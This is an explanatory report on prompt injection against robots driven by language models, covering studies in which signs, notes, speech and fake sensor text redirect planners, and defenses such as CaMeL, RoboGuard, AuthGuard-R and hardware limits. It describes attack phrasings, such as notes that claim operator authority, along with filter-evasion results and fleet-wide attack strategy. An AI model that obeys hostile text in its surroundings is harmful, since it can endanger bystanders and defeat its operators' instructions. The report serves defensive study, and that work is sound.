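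Some of the headline figures are less reliable. The paper's summary gives a success rate of up to 95.5% for the police-car search, but the highest figure in its main results is 92.5%. The university repeats the 95.5% figure. It also gives 68.1% for drone landing, while the paper gives 72.8% on the images used to design the signs.

The landing task also ran as a continuous simulated flight, with changing height, viewing angle and lighting. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but with a sign it landed on a roof strewn with debris in 92% of flights. Signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English, so bystanders might not understand a sign that the robot can read. But simple signs often failed. In one driving example, the model detected people on the crossing and stopped despite a sign telling it to go.

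### Reading correctly and obeying wrongly

Researchers have known for years how to fool a machine's sensors. Stickers on a stop sign can make image-recognition software report a different sign, dirty-looking patterns on a road can mislead lane detection, and false laser reflections can make a machine detect obstacles that aren't there. These attacks make the machine perceive the world incorrectly, so better sensors or recognition can help.

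In the corridor test, GPT-4o perceived the scene correctly. In its written explanation, it mentioned the vehicle ahead and the risk of hitting something, but it still ordered the car forward because the sign suggested this was safe. A sharper camera would not have prevented the error and would have made the sign easier to read.

The distinction is less clear in the two drone tasks, where the text gives false information rather than an order. In one, lettering labels an ordinary car as a police car, which might also fool a human searcher. In the other, a sign labels a dangerous roof as safe. The driving tests are better evidence of misplaced obedience, because no competent driver would follow a sign into a group of pedestrians.

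Burbano and colleagues also tried an older method, a patch of meaningless colours computed to change the model's answer. In the drone-landing test, a patch covering 5.5% of the image raised the attack's success rate from 0% to 10%, and one covering 64% raised it to 40%. They used a third model for this test, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for the signs. Still, a patch that fills most of the camera's view would be hard to use on a real roof, whereas a sign would attract little attention.

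### Twenty notes on a table

Signs can work without an elaborate search. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, wrote 20 notes by category and tested them on planners for a robot arm. They photographed a table with plastic fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note. Each model received a photograph and a command, such as to put a fruit in the blue basket, and replied with a plan. The team tested the 20 notes and a harmless control note on three models, using three table layouts and three forms of the command, and repeated every combination ten times, for a total of 5,670 trials.

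The notes redirected GPT-4o in 27.0% of trials, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4% and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0%. The control note never did. These averages conceal large differences between the kinds of note:

- Notes that looked like ordinary workplace labels never worked on any model.
- Notes that claimed the authority of the system, an operator or a safety procedure redirected GPT-4o and Gemini in 57% to 80% of trials, depending on the command.
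- Notes that proposed a new sorting rule worked only when the operator's own command had stated a rule. They then succeeded in 38% of trials on Gemini and 20% on GPT-4o.

The last result is evidence against trying to protect a robot by giving it more precise instructions. GPT-4o and Gemini were most vulnerable overall when the operator had spelled out the sorting rule, perhaps because the note then had a rule to replace.

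In 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that the models read the notes and knowingly deferred to them. That is plausible, but the required format made the models choose a basket before explaining why, so their explanations may be justifications rather than the real reasons for their choices.

They also attribute Qwen's resistance mainly to paying less attention to text, and warn that a more conspicuous note might overcome it. Their figures suggest that Qwen was both less likely to mention what it had read and better at refusing to follow it. Qwen explicitly rejected the note in 20.2% of the failed attacks, or about 345 trials, and followed it in about 90, so it complied in about a fifth of the trials in which it mentioned a note. The same calculation gives about 58% for Gemini and 77% for GPT-4o.

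Three simple defences greatly reduced the attack's success rate. Adding an instruction to ignore text in the scene lowered it to 6.7% on GPT-4o, 0.3% on Gemini and zero on Qwen. Asking the same model to check the plan in a separate request lowered it to 4.1%, 2.9% and zero. Software that covered all writing in the photograph before the planner saw it stopped every attack. But the team did not rewrite the notes to get around the defences, as a determined attacker would. A robot that has to read medicine labels or warehouse shelves also could not use software that covers all writing.

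### Speech, range sensors and a filter

Cameras are only one route by which an attacker can get text into a robot's planner. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) tested three routes on a simulated wheeled robot running ROS 2, a common software framework for robots. The robot's task was to go to one zone, and the injected text directed it to another. Dorzhiev tried three phrasings of that text on five language models, with 100 runs for each combination.

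The attacks succeeded in 83.5% of runs on average. The largest Llama model and the smallest model in the test, Google's Gemma, followed all three phrasings every time, while a smaller Llama model and a Qwen model always followed two phrasings and always ignored the other. Size didn't predict safety in this group, but the study tested too few models to show whether larger ones are generally safer.

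The fifth model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, followed one of the phrasings in 61 of 100 runs, after following it in all five runs of an earlier sample. At a true rate of 61%, five out of five would happen about 8% of the time (0.61⁵ ≈ 0.08), so such small samples can be misleading. The 61% is probably too low, because Dorzhiev counted as failures 15 runs in which the model's server answered too late.

For the second route, a computer voice spoke the injected text and speech-recognition software transcribed it. The software badly garbled one phrasing, yet the robot still went to the wrong zone in 29 of 30 runs, so garbled words can still work. But Dorzhiev transcribed each recording once and reused the result, which makes the test weak evidence of how the attack would perform in a noisy room. The camera test was also limited because it used only five computer-generated images.

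The third route used false readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The planner received these readings as a written description of its surroundings and stopped or turned in all 90 runs, although there was no obstacle. This was closer to code-level takeover, because the attacker needed access to the robot's internal messages. As Dorzhiev acknowledges, someone with that access could have driven the motors directly. Authenticating the messages would close this route, as it would on a car's CAN bus, but it would not protect against a hostile sign, because the image of the sign is genuine and comes from the robot's own camera.

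Dorzhiev also built a filter that looked for suspicious text and sent doubtful cases to a second language model. It stopped all the known attacks and let through all 20 of the harmless commands he tried. When he disguised the attacks in 19 ways, 58 of 570 attempts (10.2%) got past the filter and redirected the robot. All 58 came from two of the disguises, which worked 30 and 28 times out of 30, so the average understates the risk from an attacker who finds either one.

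### How one robot's sign reaches another

When robots that work together share a planner, a sign seen by one can influence the rest. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) tested this in a simulated kitchen, where a single GPT-4o-mini model chose the actions of up to three robots putting food in a fridge. The researchers inserted an instruction to break a mug and an egg directly into the text of a robot's observations, which assumes that the camera would have read it without error.

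With two robots, Alice and Bob, text in Alice's observations led Bob to carry out part of the attack in all five runs, even though his own observations contained nothing hostile. Text in Bob's observations affected Alice in none of five runs. Nagaraja and colleagues say this is because Alice comes first in the shared input, so the model has already chosen her action before it encounters Bob's text. That can't be quite right, since a language model receives its entire input before it writes anything. The order may still matter for another reason, and the difference between the two results is unlikely to be chance.

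The attack could also be hard to notice. In 13 of the 30 main runs with several robots and injected text, the team both finished its work and did what the attacker wanted, so a supervisor who checked only the fridge would have seen nothing wrong. When the text was in Alice's observations, Bob did most of the damage while she kept working, so an investigator looking at the robots' movements would have suspected the wrong one. Logs therefore need to record what each robot saw as well as what it did.

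Giving each robot its own request to the model, containing only its own observations, reduced the spread from three runs in five to none. It did not protect Alice from text in her own view. The robots still shared a memory, and a message designed to exploit this got Bob to break the egg in one run out of five. With so few runs, these rates are rough, but the routes of attack are clear enough for designers to act on. If robots share memories, designers need to record which robot each memory came from and whether it originated as text the robot saw in its surroundings.

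The researchers also tried a more complicated goal: having a single robot put a knife in a microwave, which took four dependent steps. When they placed text among the robot's observations, it carried out an average of 63% of the simpler attack but only 15% of this one. At least for this model, a sign was much better at causing one bad action than at directing a plan with several steps.

### An input that nobody can sign or close

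Of the nine cases, this one least resembles the car hacks. Sprint could block the Jeep's open port, and Tesla could require digital signatures on its cars' software. Neither defense would stop an attack by sign, because the robot reads the sign through its camera and writing on a street carries no digital signature. The backdoor that researchers at Binghamton put in a robot's planner required access to the model, but an attacker with a sign only has to put it where the robot will see it.

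Some signs could still carry proof of who issued them. Cardenas, who co-led the CHAI study, plans to investigate ways to authenticate written instructions. A warehouse could put coded marks on its own notices and have its robots ignore any others. A car could compare permanent road signs with a map. Burbano and colleagues point out that this works only where everyone entitled to give instructions is known in advance. It fails on a public street or in a disaster zone, where the most important sign may be one a police officer made ten minutes ago.

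A more practical rule is to let writing make a robot more careful but never less. A car could slow down for a handwritten warning but refuse to treat any sign as evidence that a crossing is clear. This would have stopped the most dangerous driving attacks. It would not have stopped notes that declared a basket off limits, which were among the most effective attacks in the robot-arm study. A false warning could also still stop a car in the fast lane. The rule makes collisions less likely but disruption easier, which is usually acceptable for a slow delivery robot but harder to justify for a car on a motorway.

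Physical signs have some disadvantages for an attacker. Someone has to put them up, they affect only machines that pass by, and people can see and remove them. But a screen could show the message briefly and then go blank. A robot should therefore save the images it uses to make decisions, since they might be the only evidence of an attack.

### How far the results reach

None of the four studies of injected text tested a commercial robot as sold. The Santa Cruz car was a research vehicle, the robot arm never moved, and the other two studies took place in simulation. RoboPAIR and the attack on the G1 used commercial robots, but the attacker addressed the robot directly rather than through a sign. It is well established that vision-language models can follow hostile signs, but much less certain that any particular product will.

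The experiments also left out layers of control that a product might have. Burbano and colleagues counted wrong commands from the model, and in the corridor test no other system checked whether the way was clear. Even the 2014 Jeep had a collision system that could brake automatically. A similar system might stop a hijacked car from hitting a pedestrian, even if a sign had caused its planner to issue the wrong command. In the simulated kitchen, nearly every harmful action the model attempted succeeded, but the researchers had assumed a robot without safety filters.

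Such layers protect against some errors better than others. Collision braking can detect a person in the road, but it would not stop a drone from following the wrong car or an arm from putting medicine in the wrong box, because these movements are physically safe. An action gate would need information about the task to catch these errors.

Most of these figures also measure a single decision, but a moving robot makes many. A car might correct a wrong answer a moment later, or a sign that usually fails might succeed once as the car approaches. The simulated landings suggest that looking repeatedly doesn't necessarily help the robot, but they cover only one task.

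The results also call for caution because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and none of the four studies tested the models that Google DeepMind builds specifically for robots. Newer models may be better at judging which instructions to follow, but they are also better at reading, and better reading may have made GPT-4o easier to hijack than InternVL. The published results don't show which effect is stronger. Dorzhiev's tests found no clear link between a model's size and its vulnerability, which is a reason not to assume that the problem will disappear as models improve.

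Testing whether a robot obeys signs costs its maker little, since the equipment is a printer and some tape. The test should use the complete product, with its collision system and other checks switched on, and testers who keep changing the signs when one fails. It should count harmful movements separately from wrong answers. A robot whose planner often follows signs may be safe enough to sell if its other controls prevent the harm, but a cheaper robot with the same planner and without those controls may not be safe enough.

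## CaMeL and action gates: limiting what a hijacked planner can do

A hostile sign or message causes physical harm only if the planner follows it and the rest of the machine carries out the planner's commands. AI developers try to stop planners from following such text by training the models and filtering what they read. In case these defenses fail, other designs limit either what the planner can see or which of its commands the machine will carry out.

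### What training and filtering achieve

Recent models are harder to mislead than older ones. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, the model roughly matched or beat its predecessor on every prompt-injection test reported. Earlier that month, Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

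However, resisting instructions from strangers and refusing a harmful user are separate abilities. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 5.5 as an agent without its extra production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

OpenAI reports that new training made GPT-6 Astra much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this is only indirect evidence of how well Astra resists hidden instructions. OpenAI also monitors the public version of Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever it uses tools. This monitoring might detect a hijacked agent, though OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

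These comparisons go out of date quickly. Anthropic released stronger models on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the September results no longer describe its best models. A robot maker also can't tell from these comparisons how often an attack still works.

VentureBeat reported attack success rates for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, a prompt-injection attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

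If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would succeed within ten attempts about 86% of the time (1 − 0.822¹⁰), and almost always within 200. The real figure stayed below 80%, so attacks probably failed nearly every time in some test situations and succeeded quickly in others. A robot maker therefore needs results for its own robot's tasks, because an average over somebody else's tasks could be far too high or far too low.

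Filters that look for malicious text have often failed against attackers who adapt. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains that attackers can rephrase an attack in endless ways, so no list of forbidden phrases can be complete. He supports measures that make attacks harder, such as marking outside content as data, but warns buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

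He thinks there is a strong possibility that the weakness will never disappear, because language models don't firmly separate instructions from data. A new kind of model that does could still prove him wrong. Until one exists, he advises designers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can call. If they can't accept the risk that remains after adding protections, a language model may be the wrong component for the job.

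Developers are now adding language models to most kinds of software, and he also expects a wave of attacks like the one on SQL databases if they don't plan for prompt injection. SQL injection became known in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, by which time many websites relied on SQL databases and few had protected them. Safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches. He most trusts deterministic protections outside the model, which limit what the system can do regardless of what text gets in.

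### CaMeL: making the plan before reading the note

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, introduced CaMeL, which divides an agent's work between two language models and ordinary software. David C calls the paper one of the first major publications on limiting prompt injection through a system's design.

Suppose an office manager tells a delivery robot to take the parcel at the front desk to the room written on the parcel's note. The note gives Room 12, but somebody has added a line directing the robot to the car park.

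The first model, the planner, receives the manager's request and a list of the robot's tools, but never the note. It writes a short program to photograph the note, find the room number, drive to that room and release the parcel. The note's author cannot add a step to this program because the planner finishes writing it before the note is read.

A second model reads the photograph. It has no tools, so it cannot move the robot even if the added line misleads it. The program requests a room number, and software rejects any answer in another form, such as "car park".

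An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time and labels every value with its source. If the program calculates a new value from an old one, the new value inherits the label. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against rules that someone wrote in advance. For this robot, the rules might look like this:

| Value | Source | What the rules allow |
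|---|---|---|
| The parcel at the front desk | The manager's request | The robot may pick it up |
| Room 12 | The note | The robot may drive there if it is on the list of delivery rooms |
| A request to unlock a side door | The note | Nothing, because only the manager may ask for this |

Simon Willison had suggested a similar pair of models in 2023. With two models alone, the second model's answer can have the right form and still be wrong. CaMeL's labels and rules deal with this problem. If the added line says Room 14, the second model may return "14", and the robot will then deliver the parcel to the wrong room unless a rule limits it to the addressee's room.

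CaMeL can therefore guarantee that outside text will not add steps to the plan or send a value somewhere the rules forbid, but not that the text is true. The protection also depends on how good the rules are. If a maker handles every doubtful case by asking the user, users will approve some requests carelessly, as researchers have measured with other agents.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks that includes prompt-injection attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an agent without protection. That is about one-twelfth fewer tasks, a reasonable loss for an assistant that handles email and bank transfers. AgentDojo doesn't include robot tasks, and the loss would probably be larger for robots.

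### When a robot has to change its plan

CaMeL has trouble with tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads, such as a request to do whatever a certain email asks. Such requests are fairly unusual in an office, but a robot continually has to adjust to what it finds. The camera it uses to see that a door is closed can also pick up an attacker's instructions from a sign on the door.

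The planner can prepare for some changes by writing branches into the program, such as taking the back corridor if the main one is blocked. Someone who fakes a blockage can then choose between the two routes but can't add a third. Ordinary navigation software can also steer around a chair without involving the planner.

Nobody can write a branch for an event they didn't foresee, such as a spill, a person lying on the floor, or a colleague who tells the robot that the addressee has moved. To respond sensibly, the planner needs a description of the scene. If that description is in ordinary language, it could include a stranger's instructions, which CaMeL is meant to keep from reaching the planner.

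A compromise would be to give the planner only facts from a fixed list, such as "path blocked" or "person within two metres", taken from range sensors where possible. A sign could not insert a new instruction through this list. But the robot could not respond to anything the list left out, including many situations in which people would most want it to use its judgement.

CaMeL suits robots derived from Google's RT-2 even less, because they have no written program to protect and cannot keep the sign from reaching the part that acts. For these robots, and for any robot that has to replan freely, protection has to come after the planner.

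### RoboGuard: rules fitted to the surroundings

An action gate lets the planner read everything, then checks the actions it proposes. It works like the gateway in a car that checks messages on their way to the brakes, but it also needs information about the robot's surroundings. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents a gate called RoboGuard, which works out its detailed rules as the robot moves. Some of the same researchers had created RoboPAIR, the program that writes jailbreaks for robots.

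The robot's designer first gives RoboGuard general rules and a description of what the robot can do. The experiments used three rules: respect people's privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.

While the robot works, RoboGuard receives the robot's world model, a map of the places the robot can reach and the objects and people it has detected there. A language model applies each general rule to this map, reasoning step by step, and writes the result as a formal constraint. For example, if the map shows a person in region 3, the constraint might be "never go to region 3". This language model never receives the user's request, so a jailbreak sent to the planner doesn't reach it.

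Ordinary software then checks the planner's proposal against the constraints, which are written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always, never or eventually happen. The software converts the constraints into a state machine and runs the proposed actions through it in order. If the state machine ends in a permitted state, the robot carries out the plan. Otherwise the software discards the plan and follows the constraints alone.

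Ravichandran and colleagues prove that this second stage always produces a plan that satisfies the constraints, whatever the planner proposed. The proof doesn't cover the first stage. If the language model omits a constraint there, the software won't enforce it.

The RoboGuard paper tested the system on a planner based on GPT-4o, using seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as colliding with a person, blocking an emergency exit and secretly watching someone. Each behaviour had ten wordings, and each wording was tried in three simulated settings, making 210 trials for every type of attack. The table shows how often the robot would have carried out the harmful plan.

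| Attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Standard jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared in advance | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, adapting to the guarded robot | – | 2.5% |
| The same, with access to the world model | – | 2.9% |
| The same, with access to the gate's constraints | – | 3.8% |
| The same, with access to both | – | 5.2% |

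The last row is the most useful to a robot maker because it comes closest to simulating a determined attacker who has studied the product. The failure rate there roughly doubles but stays low. Many defences fail once somebody designs an attack against them, but RoboGuard withstood at least one serious attempt.

The results depend heavily on the quality of the gate's reasoning. In one set of simulated environments, RoboPAIR succeeded in 4.3% of trials against the full system, 12.8% when the language model wrote constraints without reasoning first, and 25.7% when the model's output was also made more random. Most of the remaining failures involved complicated conditions or subtle meanings, such as the fact that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

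The team also installed RoboGuard on a real wheeled robot. RoboPAIR had made the unguarded robot accept all 35 harmful requests, and RoboGuard blocked all 35. With only 35 trials, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 8%. In one test, the instruction was to find a person and run into them. The robot's map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let it explore. Once the robot detected a person, RoboGuard wrote a new constraint and stopped the approach. A gate that checked the plan only at the start would have let the robot continue.

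Checking a plan took one request to a language model and about 4,300 tokens, whereas RoboPAIR needed 15 requests and between 20,000 and 53,000 tokens to prepare an attack. Ravichandran and colleagues regard this as an extra burden on attackers, but the burden is small because an attacker can prepare one prompt that may work on many robots, while the owner has to check every plan.

All these attacks were jailbreaks. An instruction on a sign might reach RoboGuard through the map instead. The gate's language model doesn't see the user's words, but it does read the map, so if the map included the text of signs, the model would read a stranger's words. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly compromised world model would cause safety failures, and say that preventing this requires separate protection for the robot's perception.

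### Safe but not authorised

Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) argue in *AuthGuard-R* that most robot defences check whether an action is safe but not whether it is authorised. An action is safe if it doesn't break a physical or other safety rule, and authorised if the person in charge has approved it. RoboGuard, for example, would have no reason to stop a robot from taking a parcel to the wrong room without approval, since nobody gets hurt.

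Their main example is a hospital robot that carries a package of medicine from the pharmacy to Nurse Station 101. On the way, its camera captures a printed notice that redirects all deliveries to Station 103. The notice may be genuine, malicious or out of date. A safety check approves every movement because the route to Station 103 has no obstacles and the robot never exceeds a speed limit, but a patient doesn't get the medicine.

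Other unauthorised actions also involve no collision. A robot arm might pick up the wrong container, or a cleaning robot might photograph a private office instead of the corridor. Chepuri and Srivastava call this kind of attack safety-compliant mission hijacking. It deserves more attention than it has had, since thieves and spies have good reason to avoid collisions that would get the robot noticed.

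AuthGuard-R turns the operator's request into a structured mission that names the robot, the actions it may take, the objects it may handle, the areas it may enter, numerical limits such as top speed, and an expiry time. The operator checks the mission and signs it cryptographically. "Bring the package to the office" isn't precise enough to sign, so the system has to prompt the operator to specify which package and which office.

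The planner can read anything and propose anything. Software translates each proposal into a standard form and records the source of every detail in it. One gate checks the proposal against the signed mission, a separate gate checks that it is safe, and the robot moves only if the proposal passes both.

A camera may report that a door is closed, but text from a camera can't change the destination. To send the medicine to Station 103, the operator has to sign a new version of the mission. Riskier actions can require a second person's approval or a set number of signatures from a larger group. Each signed mission works only on the robot it was signed for and has a one-time number that prevents anyone from reusing it after it is complete.

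AuthGuard-R suits robots better than CaMeL in one respect, because it fixes only the limits on the robot's steps in advance, whereas CaMeL fixes the steps themselves. If the main corridor is blocked, the planner can look at the scene and propose the back corridor, which the gate will accept as long as the mission includes it. The operator has to anticipate which areas the robot may need, but not every event along the way.

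Chepuri and Srivastava first wrote eleven unauthorised actions by hand, making sure that each would satisfy a safety gate. The safety gate alone therefore accepted all eleven, while the two gates together rejected them all and accepted seven legitimate actions. This confirms that the gap exists but doesn't show how often real attackers would find it.

They then ran 240 trials in which injected text tried to change the mission. Half the trials used fixed wordings, and in the other half a second model kept revising the wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorised action in 11 of 60 trials with fixed wordings and 12 of 60 with revised ones. The open model Qwen2.5 7B did so in 50 of 60 and 36 of 60, so revising the text didn't always strengthen the attack. In total, the planners proposed unauthorised actions in 109 trials, and AuthGuard-R rejected all of them.

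Claude Haiku 4.5 was the more resistant model on average, but with the fixed wordings it followed requests to take a different object ten times out of ten. It ignored nearly everything else, so a maker that had tested only changes of destination would have considered it immune.

The perfect score means that the gate enforced the missions as written. In an early run, a mission omitted the condition that the robot could return to its base only when its battery was low, so the gate accepted an action it should have refused. After Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. A maker is much more likely to make this kind of mistake than an attacker is to forge a signature.

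AuthGuard-R has not yet run on a robot or in a robot simulator, and seven legitimate actions are far too few to show how often it would interfere with normal work. Signing missions makes more sense in a hospital than in a home. Few people would review a list of permitted objects before asking for a cup of tea, so a home robot would need standing permissions for ordinary jobs, and the broader those permissions are, the more a hijacker could do.

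### Limits on speed, force and area

Some limits, such as a cap on speed or force in the motor controller, apply to every task, whatever the planner commands. They need neither a language model nor a signed mission.

The AuthGuard-R trials suggest why the planner should not choose these numbers. One category of attack used injected text to try to raise a value such as speed, force or duration above what the mission allowed. The planner raised the value in all 20 trials with Qwen2.5 7B and in 3 of 20 with Claude Haiku 4.5.

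A lower speed limit does more than its size suggests, because the energy of a moving robot grows with the square of its speed:

E = ½mv²

A 60-kilogram delivery robot has 120 joules of kinetic energy at two metres per second and 7.5 joules, a sixteenth as much, at half a metre per second. Its braking distance shrinks in the same proportion, which gives a person or a sensor more chance to prevent a collision.

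Limits on force are harder to choose, since a robot arm that can lift a full saucepan can also hurt someone's hand. One answer is for the motor controller to enforce a maximum that no task may exceed, and for the signed mission to set a lower limit for each job. An arm carrying a paper cup would then never have the force needed to lift the saucepan, and a hijacked planner could misuse only the force that the current job requires.

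An area limit keeps the robot out of places such as a stairwell, a car park or a child's bedroom. It relies on the robot's estimate of its position. Chepuri and Srivastava point out that if the robot's software reports Room 101 while the robot is in Room 103, a correct check will approve an action in the wrong place. For the most dangerous boundaries, a physical barrier or a sensor that detects the edge of a step is better than a boundary set only on a map.

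These limits are crude, but a tester can measure them with a stopwatch and a force gauge, and unlike the results of any planner test, the measurements will still hold after the maker replaces the AI model. The limits still allow many kinds of harm, since a slow, weak robot can film someone, deliver the wrong medicine or leave a gas tap open.

### False alarms that hold a robot still

Every gate gives an attacker a new way to disrupt the robot, by making the gate refuse its actions. Chepuri and Srivastava list attacks in which false but plausible warnings keep a robot stopped or make it replan repeatedly. The robot does nothing unsafe at any moment, but the medicine doesn't arrive. A false wet-floor sign might do this to a cautious robot, and the person putting it up would look like a member of staff.

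Gates also stop robots by mistake. If a gate wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate actions and a job takes 50 actions, the chance of at least one false refusal is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. RoboGuard let the real robot complete all ten safe tasks in its test, which is encouraging, but ten tasks are too few to rule out a failure rate of one in five.

Planners make the problem worse by being inconsistent. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a robot behaved differently when told to "grab" a ball than when told to "pick up" the same ball. A gate that expects one form of plan may refuse another with the same meaning, and an owner who has to help the robot every day will eventually turn the gate off.

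AuthGuard-R blocks actions by default, so the robot doesn't carry out an action if a signature is invalid, a detail is missing or the gate's own software fails. If the gate crashes, the controller must never fall back on the planner's raw commands, because an attacker could then bypass the gate by crashing it.

For some machines, doing nothing is dangerous. A kitchen robot that freezes while a pan is heating leaves the stove on. AuthGuard-R therefore allows a short list of emergency actions without new approval, each under narrow conditions: stop moving, release a dangerous force, return to a marked safe position or call for help. The kitchen robot's list would have to include turning off the heat, and a car's would have to include leaving the fast lane before stopping. No single safe state suits every machine, so someone has to write a list for each one.

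The emergency list also needs protection from misuse. If a robot returned to its base whenever it read a sign with that instruction, an attacker could end its mission by putting one up. Chepuri and Srivastava want a signed instruction before text can end a mission. That is sensible for text on a wall, but a person who shouts "stop" because the robot is on their foot should not need a signature.

It would be better to let anyone stop the robot but make it hard to keep it stopped. The robot could halt at once for any warning, then use its range sensors to check whether the danger is real. If they detect nothing, it could continue at walking pace, and after the second or third warning it could call its operator. The planner should not be able to overrule a stop, since a hijacked planner would do so immediately. An attacker could still delay the robot by a few minutes, which is tolerable for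 a parcel but serious for urgent medicine, so a hospital should have a person ready to take over.

### Multiplying miss rates

Because training, CaMeL's labels, action gates and speed limits each miss something, a maker will want several of them. Suppose a planner follows 10% of hostile instructions and a gate fails to stop 5% of harmful plans. If the two failures are independent, the chance that an attack gets past both is

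0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005,

or one in 200. A third independent layer that missed 10% would reduce it to one in 2,000. Three mediocre protections could beat one very good one.

The multiplication is valid only if the gate catches attacks that have fooled the planner as often as it catches others. If the planner and the gate use the same model, they may misunderstand the same situations. The gate might then miss half of the plans that result from a successful attack, and the combined rate would be 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05, ten times the earlier figure. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the increase.

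A maker can avoid this error by testing the layers together, as RoboGuard's evaluation did. Attacks prepared in advance with RoboPAIR worked in 92.3% of trials without the gate and 2.3% with it, so the gate missed about 2.5% of the plans it needed to stop. This calculation doesn't assume that the layers fail independently. But RoboGuard and the planner both used GPT-4o and relied on the same world model, so an attack that put false information into the map could mislead both. The test didn't include such an attack.

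Layers are less likely to fail together when they have less in common, which is another reason to get a judge like PROTEA's from a different supplier than the planner. A gate that measures distances with a range sensor will not share a camera's errors, and a speed limit in the motor controller depends on neither a model nor a map.

Even well-separated layers inside each robot don't make the robots in a fleet fail independently. Suppose someone sends the same hostile message to 10,000 robots, and each has a one-in-200 chance of obeying it. If the robots failed independently, about 50 would obey, and the number would almost never exceed 100.

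Robots of the same model have the same planner, gate and rules, so they will mostly react the same way to a given message. In the extreme case, there is a 99.5% chance that none obeys the message and a 0.5% chance that all 10,000 do. The average is still 50, but a fleet owner who has planned for 50 incidents could not cope with 10,000 at once.

An attacker who owns one of the robots can also improve those odds by testing different messages on it in private. If each message had an independent 0.5% chance of working, 200 messages would produce at least one success about 63% of the time, and 1,000 would do so more than 99% of the time. The results for Opus 4.6 suggest that real attempts are less independent, so the search could take longer or fail. If it succeeds, the attacker can send only the working message to other robots, and the one-in-200 odds would no longer apply.

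David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, since attackers usually have to refine an attack before it succeeds. A robot maker could do the same by having every gate report its refusals. Hundreds of refusals from a single robot in one week could be the only warning before an attack on the rest of the fleet, although the maker would get no warning if the attacker kept the test robot offline. The maker could also install one gate design in half of the fleet and a different design in the other half. A message that got past one design would then work on at most 5,000 robots unless it also got past the other, but the maker would have to test and update both.

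## The EU Cyber Resilience Act and the first agent security standards

In Europe, a carmaker must convince an authority that a new model is secure before selling it. Robots and AI assistants need no such approval, but the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) gives their makers several similar duties. Makers have had to report attacks since September 11, 2026, and most of the duties apply from December 11, 2027. In the United States, federal work on agent security has focused on tests, consultations and voluntary standards.

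### Which products the Act covers

The Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU that people can be expected to connect to a device or network, even indirectly. That includes walking robots, robot vacuums, smart locks and apps. It also covers a maker's own online services if the product needs them for one of its functions, such as a service that lets an owner control a lamp by phone. Shark's cloud service, which let someone with one vacuum's certificate send commands to other vacuums, and the Unitree service that gave out robots' keys would probably both count.

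A staff website like Subaru's, which exposed millions of cars, is harder to classify. The Act doesn't cover websites that don't support a product's functions, and a robot maker could argue that its robots work without the staff portal. An authority could reply that the robot itself must protect its commands from manipulation that the user has not authorised. The authority's argument looks stronger, but it is open to dispute.

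The Act does not cover cars because they have their own approval rules. It also excludes medical devices, certified aircraft and products developed exclusively for defence. Ghost Robotics sells its Vision 60 to both armed forces and security teams, so the exemption may depend on whether the company developed a particular version only for the military. An ordinary Unitree robot is still covered even if a police force buys it.

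### Security by design

A maker must start with a risk assessment that covers users' health and safety. This resembles the car industry's threat analysis, but the Act prescribes no scoring method. The maker then applies the Act's security requirements that are relevant to the product. Several of these are meant to prevent problems seen in earlier cases.

| Requirement | A failure of this kind |
|---|---|
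| Control who has access | The Vision 60's control interface required no login |
| Protect programs and commands from unauthorised changes | Unitree's robots accepted altered firmware |
| Limit the damage a successful attack can do | The G1's voice agent could run commands as root |
| Install security updates automatically by default, where applicable | Owners of KARR car alarms had to install the repair through an app |
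| Record access and changes | Investigators could not easily tell a hacked Jeep from a faulty one |

Most makers may check their own products against these requirements. The rules are stricter for products listed as "important", which include smart locks, security cameras, smart home virtual assistants and some connected toys. Makers of these may assess their own products only if they have fully applied recognised standards or a suitable certification scheme. Otherwise an independent body has to examine the product.

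Robots are not a category on the list, and building a listed product into a robot does not by itself put the robot on it. A virtual assistant may therefore face a stricter check than a humanoid robot that contains the same assistant and can also walk and lift things. This difference is hard to justify by the harm each could do. The European Commission can add categories to the list, and robots with strong motors would be a sensible addition.

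### Five years of free updates

Makers must repair vulnerabilities "without delay" and give consumers free security updates. They must do this for as long as people can be expected to use the product, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. Buyers must be able to see the month and year when support ends. Each update must stay available for at least ten years.

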